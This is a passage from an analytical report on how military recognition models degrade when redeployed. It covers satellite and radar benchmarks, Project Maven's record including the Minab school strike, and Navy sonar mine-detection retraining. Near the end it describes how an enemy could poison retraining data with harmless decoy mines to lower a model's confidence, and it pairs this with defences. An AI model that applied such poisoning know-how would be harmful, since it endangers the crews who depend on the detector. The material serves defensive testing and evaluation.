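| Fine-tuning with location (Crasto and Rolf) | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |
| A few unlabelled images (Kamakshidasan and colleagues) | 59.0% | 46.5% | 12.5 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained model is about 15 points more accurate in the worst region than the original models were, but its accuracy there is still far below its average. A smaller gap between average and worst-region accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model does better in the worst region. The method that uses unlabelled images has a smaller gap than ordinary fine-tuning because its average is lower, while its accuracy in the worst region is about the same.

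Adding location narrowed the gap but lowered average accuracy by half a point. In Crasto and Rolf's best version, the model has a separate final stage for each continent. A second network turns latitude and longitude into a description of the place, which the model uses to weight each continent's stage. For an image from North Africa, the model could then use some of what it learned from similar places elsewhere.

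A military moving to a completely new theatre would probably gain less from this method. FMoW's training set contains images from all five regions, so the model was trained on at least some African images. The model also learns its description of places partly from pictures posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and these may not match how a region looks after months of war.

### Predicting the loss between countries

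Commanders would like to know before a move whether to expect a large loss. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, tested several ways to predict it, using FMoW images from 25 countries. For each pair of countries, they trained one model in each and tested both in the second country. The loss is the relative difference between the two:

loss = (accuracy of the local model − accuracy of the imported model) ÷ accuracy of the local model

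For example, if a local model scores 60% and an imported one 45%, the loss is a quarter. This measure accounts for some countries being harder than others, since both models are scored on the same test.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the losses with several measures of how different the countries are. Distance in kilometres was a weak predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relation, and 1 means the measure ranked all the pairs correctly). Similarity between the images did better, at 0.46. The best predictor, at 0.65, compared learned descriptions of the places. It needed only their coordinates, so it could help planners decide where to test first, before they have any images. But it accounted for only about 41% of the variation in losses, and its correlation was just 0.33 on another dataset, of everyday objects, so a favourable prediction does not justify skipping the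 test.

Accuracy on familiar data is some help in choosing between models, but it isn't enough on its own. *Accuracy on the Line* found that it correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data. In Shaya's radar tests, SARATR-X and the network pretrained on photographs were within half a point of each other on familiar scenes, but SARATR-X was six points behind on new ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SARATR-X was three points ahead on new scenes, so the training procedure matters as well as the model.

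Brown and colleagues recommend testing models on deliberately shifted data and checking that performance falls gradually as the data become less like the training set. Shaya's results at different angles show such a gradual decline. Several conditions change at once in a new theatre, and no single experiment covers them all, but testers can at least measure how sensitive a model is to each one.

### Intrusion and malware detectors

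The same problem affects software that does not process images. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined models that detect network intrusions and identify malware. They found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both tasks, and concluded that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. Old examples become less useful, and the limited supply of recent ones restricts how good a detector can become.

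RAND recommends splitting a dataset into segments to estimate how quickly performance declines. For example, engineers might train a detector on January's data and test it on data from each later month. From the resulting data decay rate, they can estimate the detector's shelf life before it needs complete retraining. If a hypothetical detector's accuracy starts at 95%, falls by 1.5 points a month and must stay above 90%, its shelf life is a little over three months.

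This estimate assumes that conditions will keep changing at about the same pace as in the past. Moving the detector to another headquarters, with different software and users, could end its shelf life within a day. Engineers can adapt the method by splitting the data by network instead of by date, then training on some networks and testing on the others. That would give them a rough idea of how much performance the detector would lose before they move it.

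RAND also suggests checking for shift with standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a single measurement, such as data packet size, this test compares the shares of the old and new data that fall below each value. The result is the largest difference between the two shares. The test needs no labels, so it is quick to run in a new place.

The test detects changes in data but does not measure accuracy. With 100,000 records in each sample, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, though it may not reduce accuracy. A test on one measurement at a time will also miss a change in how two measurements relate to each other. Like any comparison of inputs, it cannot detect a change in what the measurements mean.

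### How far public data can stand in for military data

Public datasets show how models fail, but their percentages do not apply to a military system. MSTAR contains real military vehicles, but most of its public images come from a single grassy site, and each vehicle is centred in its image. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are civilian. Liu and colleagues spaced them apart and mostly flew at night, in light wind and with no rain. FMoW covers buildings and land use. None of these tests includes an enemy using camouflage or decoys, so accuracy could fall further in war.

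They could also be smaller, because telling 40 civilian vehicles apart, some of them similar small cars, is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and an armed force may have more images of the targets it cares about. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the example of driverless cars to argue that the conditions of a measurement are part of the claim it supports. By that standard, a public benchmark can justify demanding a new test but cannot replace that test.

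Public data are more directly useful for training. Liu and colleagues first trained networks on ATRNet-STAR and then adapted them to other radar datasets with only five labelled images per class. The earlier training helped considerably with other vehicles and with aircraft, but little with ships. A force with few images of its own could start from such a network and save most of its local images for testing. Evidence of accuracy in operations has to come from systems in service, such as Project Maven.

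## Project Maven from its first deployment to the Iran campaign

Armed forces seldom publish accuracy figures for the recognition systems they use. Project Maven is a partial exception, because the general who directed it discussed its first results in 2017 and journalists have since uncovered others. Its models have been used in theatres as different as Somalia, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and in 2026 its software supported the American air campaign against Iran.

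### From sensor feeds to a human decision

Project Maven began in April 2017 by building models that recognise objects in drone video. The models drew a box around each object, labelled it and tracked it, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). A second program, Minotaur, worked out each object's coordinates and plotted them on a map. Intelligence analysts corrected wrong labels, and their corrections helped to improve the models.

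The models now feed a larger platform, the Maven Smart System, whose main developer is the software company Palantir. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, explains that the platform combines satellite, radar and infrared images with other data, such as mobile phone locations. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and uses blue for friendly troops and places that must not be attacked, such as hospitals and schools. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that soldiers review the proposals and choose targets, and the software sends each request up the chain of command for approval.

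A wrong target can therefore come from the recognition model or from the system's stored data. The model may mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher. The map can show a school in blue only if the stored data identify it as a school, and a better recognition model will not add a missing record.

### The first deployment, December 2017

Allen (2017) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. The Pentagon chose analysing drone video, most of which nobody had time to watch. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and analysts received the models in early December 2017.

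According to Government Executive, the team trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then deployed them at an undisclosed location in the same region. A few days into the trial, the computer identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and just over a week after the start, accuracy was around 80%. Government Executive doesn't give the accuracy on the day of arrival or on the archived video, so outsiders can't calculate how much accuracy the models lost in the move.

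Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in some of the training videos. He thought the first five days of a deployment were important for adjusting the algorithm. The change in surroundings was fairly small, within one region and with the same kind of sensor.

The rise to 80% is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin because the account omits how many objects the team scored. A rise from 60% to 80% would be well outside sampling error with 100 separate objects each time, but could be chance with 30. A car that stays in view for hundreds of frames should count as one object. The later video may also have been easier, and the figure applies only to that location. Each version lasted little more than a day on average, and the account mentions no regression tests on older video, so the model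 may have got worse elsewhere while it improved there.

Later reporting is less flattering. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which places the first deployment in Somalia. Special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, cites Manson's reporting that Maven reached both Somalia and the Iraq and Syria conflicts in December 2017. The official figures and the complaints may therefore come from different theatres.

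They may also measure different things. Suppose a video contains 100 real objects, and the model labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. If it also draws 100 boxes around bushes, rocks and goats, only 80 of its 200 detections, or 40%, are right. A general who counted only the real objects could then report 80% accuracy, and an operator who counted every box could complain that most were wrong, and both would be telling the truth.

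### Testing with users in the Scarlet Dragon exercises

In late 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first exercise an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of the corps's base in North Carolina, and a Marine missile system hit it. Passing the target to the missile system took 743 minutes in that exercise, but less than one minute by 2024, after at least ten exercises.

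Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to fit the exercises. The exercises started with simple simulations and ended with live fire, and served as operational tests. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, and a separate contractor set up continuous test and evaluation. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they worked with its developers to improve it across conditions. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen.

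Operational testing is supposed to provide representative users and repeated trials. The operators' willingness to switch an algorithm off is a useful safeguard, but it requires them to notice the problem. That is easier for soldiers who have used the system through several exercises than for a unit seeing it for the first time.

The published results are mostly about speed and staffing. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An exercise can show that staff can work at this pace, but a test against an inflatable tank in North Carolina is little evidence of how well the model would recognise launchers in Yemen.

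A 90-day cycle is also too long for a sudden move. The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so a full cycle beginning then would have ended in late May. Kraus reports that by May the corps had already overcome some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing Ukraine the locations of possible targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Engineers in the field can work faster than the formal cycle, but the most intensive testing may then come after a unit has started to use the system.

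### Accuracy against human analysts and in other terrain

In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* does not say who ran the tests or how many objects they included. It says that the training data came largely from deserts and that Maven's success rate drops in other environments, but gives no figures for those environments.

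Manson's book reports that the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book.

| Setting | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, a few days after arrival, 2017 | about 60% | Government Executive |
| Same location, just over a week after arrival | around 80% | Government Executive |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
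| Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests reported in 2024 | about 60% (analysts: 84%) | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

These figures do not form a trend, because the models, tasks and scoring probably differed. The comparison between Afghanistan and the Philippines is the most useful for planning a redeployment, because the same models were used in both theatres. People in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have depended on the background, as radar networks did in Shaya's experiments, or people may be harder to see against jungle. Testing a locally trained model on the same images would have shown how much of the loss came from the move.

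The algorithms also performed poorly on snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training on new images of snow would help with the first problem. For the wrecks, someone must also decide how to label them, because a burnt-out tank is still a tank but no longer worth attacking.

Human review limits the damage only to the extent that people do it, and one officer described to Manson how agreeing with the algorithm became a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If analysts judge every object for themselves, the combined accuracy should be close to their own 84%, however poor the model is. If they accept whatever the model proposes, it will be 60%, or 30% in a place like the Philippines. If they examine half the objects and accept the rest, it would be about 72% where the model is 60% accurate and 57% where it is 30% accurate. The analysts might also do worse in unfamiliar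 terrain.

Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor said the three of them were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Object detection could find the vehicle but could not determine whether the people inside were a threat.

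### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or about a third of the first day's total.

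Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, so at least half of the September users had joined since January, many of them during a war. The platform had also changed, and by then included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The officials Harper quotes celebrate the number of targets and users, but neither number measures how often the system was right in Iran.

### The school at Minab

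On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the great majority of them children. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

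Their accounts agree that the target information was out of date. The school had once been part of the Guard base and stood in the same walled compound, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators believed that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had generated the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by TRT World.

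An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

CNN's sources also said there had been warnings about old data. They said analysts could not update all the information before the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said senior commanders had ignored the warnings to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*.

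AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is less clear. In March, officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common wartime human error. By September, Bloomberg's sources were listing over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

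As reported, the error was in the record of what the school building was used for, and in the checks that should have caught it. None of these accounts attributes the strike to a recognition model that mistook the school for a military building. Retraining Maven's models on images of Iranian vehicles and terrain would not have corrected the record.

Over-reliance on AI needs a different test from recognition errors. If staff expect software to find outdated records, testers can add some to a copy of the target list before a campaign, without telling the staff which ones, and count how many the software and the staff catch. Central Command would have learned from a poor result that it needed people to check the records, or more time.

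### Checking the records for a theatre

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. A force that opens a campaign in a country where it has not recently fought should expect similarly outdated records, however well its recognition models work.

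American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, though it is unclear whether it used this process. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some of the checks would have taken little effort. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review.

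Before a campaign, a command could also check a random sample of its records against recent images and local sources. If 300 records contained no errors, the command could be 95% confident that the error rate in the whole list was below about 1%. On a list of 13,000 targets, that could still mean up to about 130 errors. A sample can reveal that a database is unfit for use, but each target still needs its own check before a strike. If each check took an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week.

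Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. These functions also need testing in each theatre, because a method that recognises Iranian schools may miss schools elsewhere. Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so an error stays in the record until someone corrects it.

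### Learning in the field

There is a good case for training a system where it will be used. No archive could have included every animal and patch of scrub at Maven's first location, and real video exposed the problem within days. The risk was also small in 2017, because the software was helping analysts look through video and they could correct a wrong box on the spot, with little time lost.

The opening of the Iran campaign had none of these advantages. Strikes cannot be undone, and American forces carried out more of them on the first day than on an average day. The Decoder cites a report that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. If engineers need about five days to adjust a model to a new place, as Shanahan suggested in 2017, forces in a campaign that begins this way will have struck many of their targets before the engineers finish.

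Learning also depends on finding out which answers were wrong. An analyst can see at once that a box contains a goat, but it may take an investigation to establish that a building was a school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one would check the answer afterwards. Without such checks, the data from strikes remains unlabelled.

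A command can learn much of what early use would teach it without acting on the system's first outputs. It can run the models on images from the new theatre for several days while analysts independently label a sample, then retrain the models and test them again on images left out of the training. Other staff can check the target records at the same time. A force under surprise attack may not have that time, and might reasonably use an imperfect system to direct analysts' attention while people verify each target. The United States and Israel started the war with Iran, so their commanders had some choice about how much to check first.

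## The US Navy's underwater recognition models and retraining for each sea

The US Navy has tried to make the kind of rapid retraining that Maven's engineers did in 2017 routine for its models that detect mines in sonar images. It began this programme, Project AMMO, in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or new surroundings. Almost all the published results concern how quickly the models can be adapted.

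### Finding mines on the seabed

An uncrewed underwater vehicle, such as the Navy's MK 18, sends out pulses of sound and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. An object on the bottom usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound cannot reach. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that recognition models had mostly replaced sailors in the slow job of going through the recordings to tell fish traps from explosives. DIU's Navy lead, Alex Campbell, said this had halved the time it takes to search the seabed for mines.

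Recognition is difficult because the seabed also produces bright echoes and shadows. *BenthicDINO* (2026) found that its model confused rocks with sand ripples for this reason. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) describes boulders and outcrops as "acoustic mimics" of man-made objects. A model trained over smooth sand has had few examples from which to learn to reject them. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, states that existing algorithms were designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life and do worse in crowded coastal waters.

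The same mine can also look different because of how the vehicle travels. On a flat seabed, simple geometry gives the length of its shadow:

shadow length = object height × horizontal distance ÷ (sonar height − object height)

A mine half a metre tall and 30 metres away casts a shadow 3.3 metres long if the sonar is 5 metres above the bottom. If rough ground forces the vehicle to rise to 10 metres, the shadow shrinks to 1.6 metres. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which presents a large collection of images from real marine surveys, found that standard models performed significantly worse when the scene, the viewing angle or the sonar's frequency band changed.

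### From six months to less than a week

Updating a model used to take about six months, which may have been partly because software was sent by mail. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reports that, according to DIU's director, Doug Beck, operators of another underwater vehicle, the Lionfish, had to take out its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

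In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, reports that AMMO's tools cut the update time by 97%. That would shorten a six-month update to between five and six days, consistent with the "less than one week" that project leader Major Nick Ksiazek gave Bloomberg. Crews can now send a new model to a vehicle when it surfaces, without taking it out of the water.

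Domino Data Lab holds the largest contract. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, reports that the Navy awarded the company up to $99.7 million while clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer gave a hypothetical example in which vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. Because this is a seller's hypothetical, it doesn't show that the Navy has retrained a model that quickly.

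None of these reports gives the share of mines that the models found before and after an update, or how much of the remaining week is spent on testing. A single figure for the whole cycle doesn't show whether time was saved by no longer using the post, which doesn't reduce safety, or by cutting tests, which does.

### The retraining cycle

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* says the unit wanted a pipeline that could monitor models in service, get data off the vehicles, retrain quickly and prepare the retrained models for particular hardware. Retraining starts with recordings from the new waters. People then have to label them, which is slow because they can't tell what an object is from its shape in a sonar image. The Navy may need a camera or a diver to identify it.

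Labellers need a random sample of the images in which the current model found nothing, as well as those it flagged. Suppose an area contains 100 mines and the model flags 80. If labellers check only what it flagged, the new training data will include none of the 20 mines it missed, and a test built from the same labels would show that the model found every mine.

Before training, engineers should set aside all the images from certain stretches of seabed for testing, because overlapping passes show the same rocks. After training, testers run the new model on those images and on a permanent set from earlier theatres. They also run the old model on both sets to tell whether retraining helped.

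A trained model is often too large to run on the vehicle. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* describes software that compresses models to a fraction of their size "with minimal accuracy loss". Even if the average loss is minimal, accuracy may drop seriously for a rare type of mine, so the compressed model should be tested on the vehicle's own processor.

An authorized person then approves the model, the crew installs it, and monitoring begins. One contractor's tool checks the incoming images for drift, and another, described in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, groups similar images so that developers can spot new kinds of target. Both tools can find images worth examining, but people still have to identify what is in them.

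If the new model is worse, the crew needs to be able to reinstall an earlier version. Slides by Chen (2025), a Navy captain, list experiment tracking and model lineage among AMMO's functions. Lineage is a record of the data, settings and earlier model that produced each version. To reinstall a version reliably, engineers also have to keep its compressed file, its test results and any software it depends on.

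Rolling back to an earlier version of a model has two limits in mine-hunting. The earlier version may be the one that performed badly in these waters, so the safe alternative may be for sailors to review every image. Reinstalling it also does not recheck areas that the faulty version has already marked as clear. The Navy can search those areas again only if it has recorded which version was used where.

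### Forgetting

Engineers usually retrain by fine-tuning the existing model, which is faster than starting again and needs fewer images. But the adjustments that reduce errors on the new images can destroy abilities the model learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured this in a model that detects drones in thermal video. They trained it on three public datasets in turn. About two-thirds of the drones in the first dataset appear medium-sized, while 88% of those in the third appear tiny and none appear large. After each stage, they tested the model on the first dataset again using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most targets with few false alarms.

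| Size of drone in the image | After dataset 1 | After dataset 2 | After dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Medium | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

The third stage erased about 90% of the original score, and the model's score on the new dataset peaked at only 0.083. With further training, that score stopped improving while the score on the first dataset kept falling, to 0.017, a decline that an engineer who watched only the new data would have missed.

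The second stage did much less damage, and the model kept 95% of its score. In this stage the researchers used distillation, which meant keeping a frozen copy of the earlier model and penalising the new one for giving different outputs. However, the second dataset was more like the first, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the stage without distillation, so it is unclear how much distillation helped.

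Replay, which mixes some old images into the new training data, also helped. The researchers added 300 of the roughly 148,000 images in the first dataset, 75 for each size of drone, and the final score on that dataset was 0.36 instead of 0.07. When they picked the images at random within each size, the score was 0.45. These are single runs, but they suggest that a small, balanced archive from every sea would be worth keeping.

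They also found that the model's learned parameters changed less in the third stage than in the second, but the third stage did far more damage. The cosine similarity between the old and new parameters was 0.987 in the third stage and 0.935 in the second, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The National Academies committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of an update, which is reasonable only if testers measure size by how much the model's behaviour changes rather than how far its parameters move.

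This was an extreme shift, and it did not involve sonar. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary pictures forget less when only the style of the images changes than when researchers add new classes. By that logic, a model should forget less when it is retrained for a new seabed with familiar mines than for one with unfamiliar mines. But Nguyen and colleagues' model had only one class throughout, the drone, so keeping the same list of targets does not guarantee that a model will avoid forgetting.

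Special training methods reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. In *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, most of the methods fell 10–20% short of the upper bound. *STAR-IOD* (2026) presents a newer method for detecting objects in such images. When its developers added new classes, performance barely changed on toll stations but dropped by 19.1% on harbours and 11.5% on bridges. The model was already relatively weak on both. If a model recognises the rarest mines least well, its ability to recognise them may be the first to decline after an update.

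### New mistakes in a better model

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still fail on objects that the old one recognised. The figures below are invented, for a test on 1,000 objects from both old and new waters:

| Object | Number | Old model's errors | Errors corrected | New mistakes | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, debris and fish traps | 800 | 105 | 66 | 11 | 50 |
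| Mines common in the new waters | 100 | 40 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Mines common in the old waters | 100 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 30 | 80 |

The new model is 92% accurate, up from 85%, and misses 30 mines instead of 45. But it misses four times as many of the mines from the old waters, which is dangerous if the vehicles return there or if an enemy uses the same types in both places.

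New mistakes are also harder to catch. A crew that has worked with a model for months learns which outputs need a second look. Seventeen of the new errors are on mines that the old model found reliably, where the crew has least reason to check.

Testers can find these errors only by running both versions on the same objects and comparing the results case by case. Overall accuracy can hide them. For example, Basha and Nambiar (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, altered a model's training so that it would rely less on the seafloor. Accuracy was 99% before and after, but the number of planes it recognised rose from 81 to 83 out of 84, while its recall on 89 ships fell from 99% to 98%, or by about one ship. These differences are too small to matter in themselves and could easily be chance. Because the training and test images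 came from the same collections, the results also don't show whether the altered model does better on an unfamiliar seabed.

### One model for every sea, or one for each

The Navy could avoid some forgetting by keeping a separate model for each theatre. The Baltic model would stay unchanged while engineers trained another for Hormuz. But five theatres and three types of sonar would mean 15 models to maintain, each with less training data than a shared one. When a new mine appeared in one sea, engineers would have to decide which other models to retrain to recognise it. Crews would also need to load the right model, and the seabed may not change at the theatre boundary on a map.

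A single general model is simpler to manage and can use data from everywhere, but each update could worsen its performance in any sea. Its test set also has to expand to cover each new theatre where it is used.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise in which engineers freeze the general model and train a small addition to it for each place. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 parameters. LoRA adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, for example 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024, which together contain 16,384 parameters, or 1.6% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, which makes rollback easy.

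*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* used this method to adapt a model trained on ordinary photographs to sonar. It compared versions at 85% recall and repeated close comparisons three times. It concluded that engineers should put their effort into a single adaptation step rather than the elaborate series of stages built on top of it. This helps a crew that is short of time. The adapted model can still fail on old data, so it needs the same tests as any other.

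### Too few real mines

Armed forces have few sonar images of enemy mines, but they have plenty of empty seabed, which can help train a recognition model. *BenthicDINO* describes a model pretrained on unlabelled sonar images from the Catalan coast, which contained almost no man-made objects. Its final stage was then trained on labelled images to outline shipwrecks in Lake Huron, recorded with a different sonar. The model did better than several trained entirely on the wreck images, but worse than one pretrained on ordinary photographs. A navy could collect such seabed images in peacetime, before it knew which mines it would face.

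More training of this kind does not always improve a model, even at the task it is meant for. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) pretrained a mine classifier on only 1,170 unlabelled sonar images, and the classifier matched or beat DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model. But the paper also found that continuing to train stronger models on sonar images could make their results worse.

Engineers can also make synthetic images by simulating a mine's echo and shadow, perhaps on top of a real recording from the new theatre. This gives them as many examples as they want, at any angle. But if every mine in the training data is synthetic and every rock is real, the model can learn to tell them apart by small differences in noise between simulated and real images, and it will then miss real mines.

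Testing on real images would expose this. Basha and Nambiar's models recognised all 80 mines in their test, but the test mixed real and synthetic images, so the perfect score does not show how well either model would find a real mine. Synthetic images are a sensible supplement for training, but testers need to report results on real mines separately, even if they have only a few.

### Learning at sea and planted data

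DARPA is seeking underwater vehicles that can unload their data for "continuous fleet-wide learning". Collecting data continuously is useful, but it is safer to update the models between missions than to let vehicles update their own during a mission, when there is usually nobody to supply correct labels. A model that trains on its own outputs will be trained to classify a missed mine as harmless seabed. Ten vehicles that each learned separately would also soon carry ten different, untested models.

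An enemy who knows that the Navy retrains on local recordings can try to influence them. If the training data contain 50 real mines of a certain shape, the enemy could lay 200 harmless objects of the same shape, which Navy divers would correctly label as harmless. Only one in five examples of that shape would then be a mine, so a well-calibrated model would give the next one a 20% chance of being real. The enemy could then lay real mines of that shape. This attack requires no access to the Navy's computers and no false labels in the training data.

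A test on recent images from the same waters would not expose the problem, because those images contain the same decoys. Testers need mine images from a trusted source, such as the Navy's own ranges, that are never used in training. A drop in recall on those images would be a warning. Engineers can also limit how much any one area contributes to the training data, and record where each image came from so that they can remove suspect ones and rebuild the model. Testing on trusted images could still miss the problem if the enemy always put a distinctive object beside its decoys. The model might learn to treat that object as a sign of safety, and no image from a Navy range would include it.

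### Approving updates in wartime

The Navy is under pressure to move faster. According to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*, the main measure in its July 2026 AI strategy is "mean time to effect", or how quickly the service turns operational data into results on the battlefield. The strategy also orders the creation of an AI War Council to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on who may deploy AI. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) gives the deadline as the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends in December 2026.

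Deciding in advance who can approve an update is a good idea if the decision also sets the tests the update must pass. A crew in the Strait of Hormuz should not have to wait for a committee in Washington to agree on an acceptable number of missed mines. If the council only reduces the number of signatures required, crews will get new models sooner without knowing whether they are better. Mean time to effect won't show whether they are, since it can improve when testers do less.

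Faster retraining also requires more testing. If a model is updated weekly instead of every six months, testers have 52 versions a year to examine instead of two, and each can lose old abilities or make new mistakes. Automated tools can run stored test images through every version, as they did for Maven, but people still have to label fresh images from a new sea.

Retraining cannot replace those tests, because training reduces errors only on the images it uses. The Navy needs one test in the new waters to check whether the existing model is good enough, and another after retraining to decide whether to switch to the new version, since keeping the old one will sometimes be better.

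## Language-model planning tools used by different commands

Commands use general-purpose language models to summarise intelligence, look up doctrine and draft plans. A command can start using one without anyone changing its parameters, whereas engineers retrain a sonar model for new waters. Because a language model generates text in response to the text it receives, commands adapt it mainly by changing that input.

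### What a command adds to the model

When a planner types a question, the software usually combines it with standing instructions and passages from the command's documents. The model may also have access to tools, such as a route calculator or a database of available aircraft. Two commands can run identical models and get answers of very different quality because their documents, tools, languages, doctrine and rules of engagement differ.

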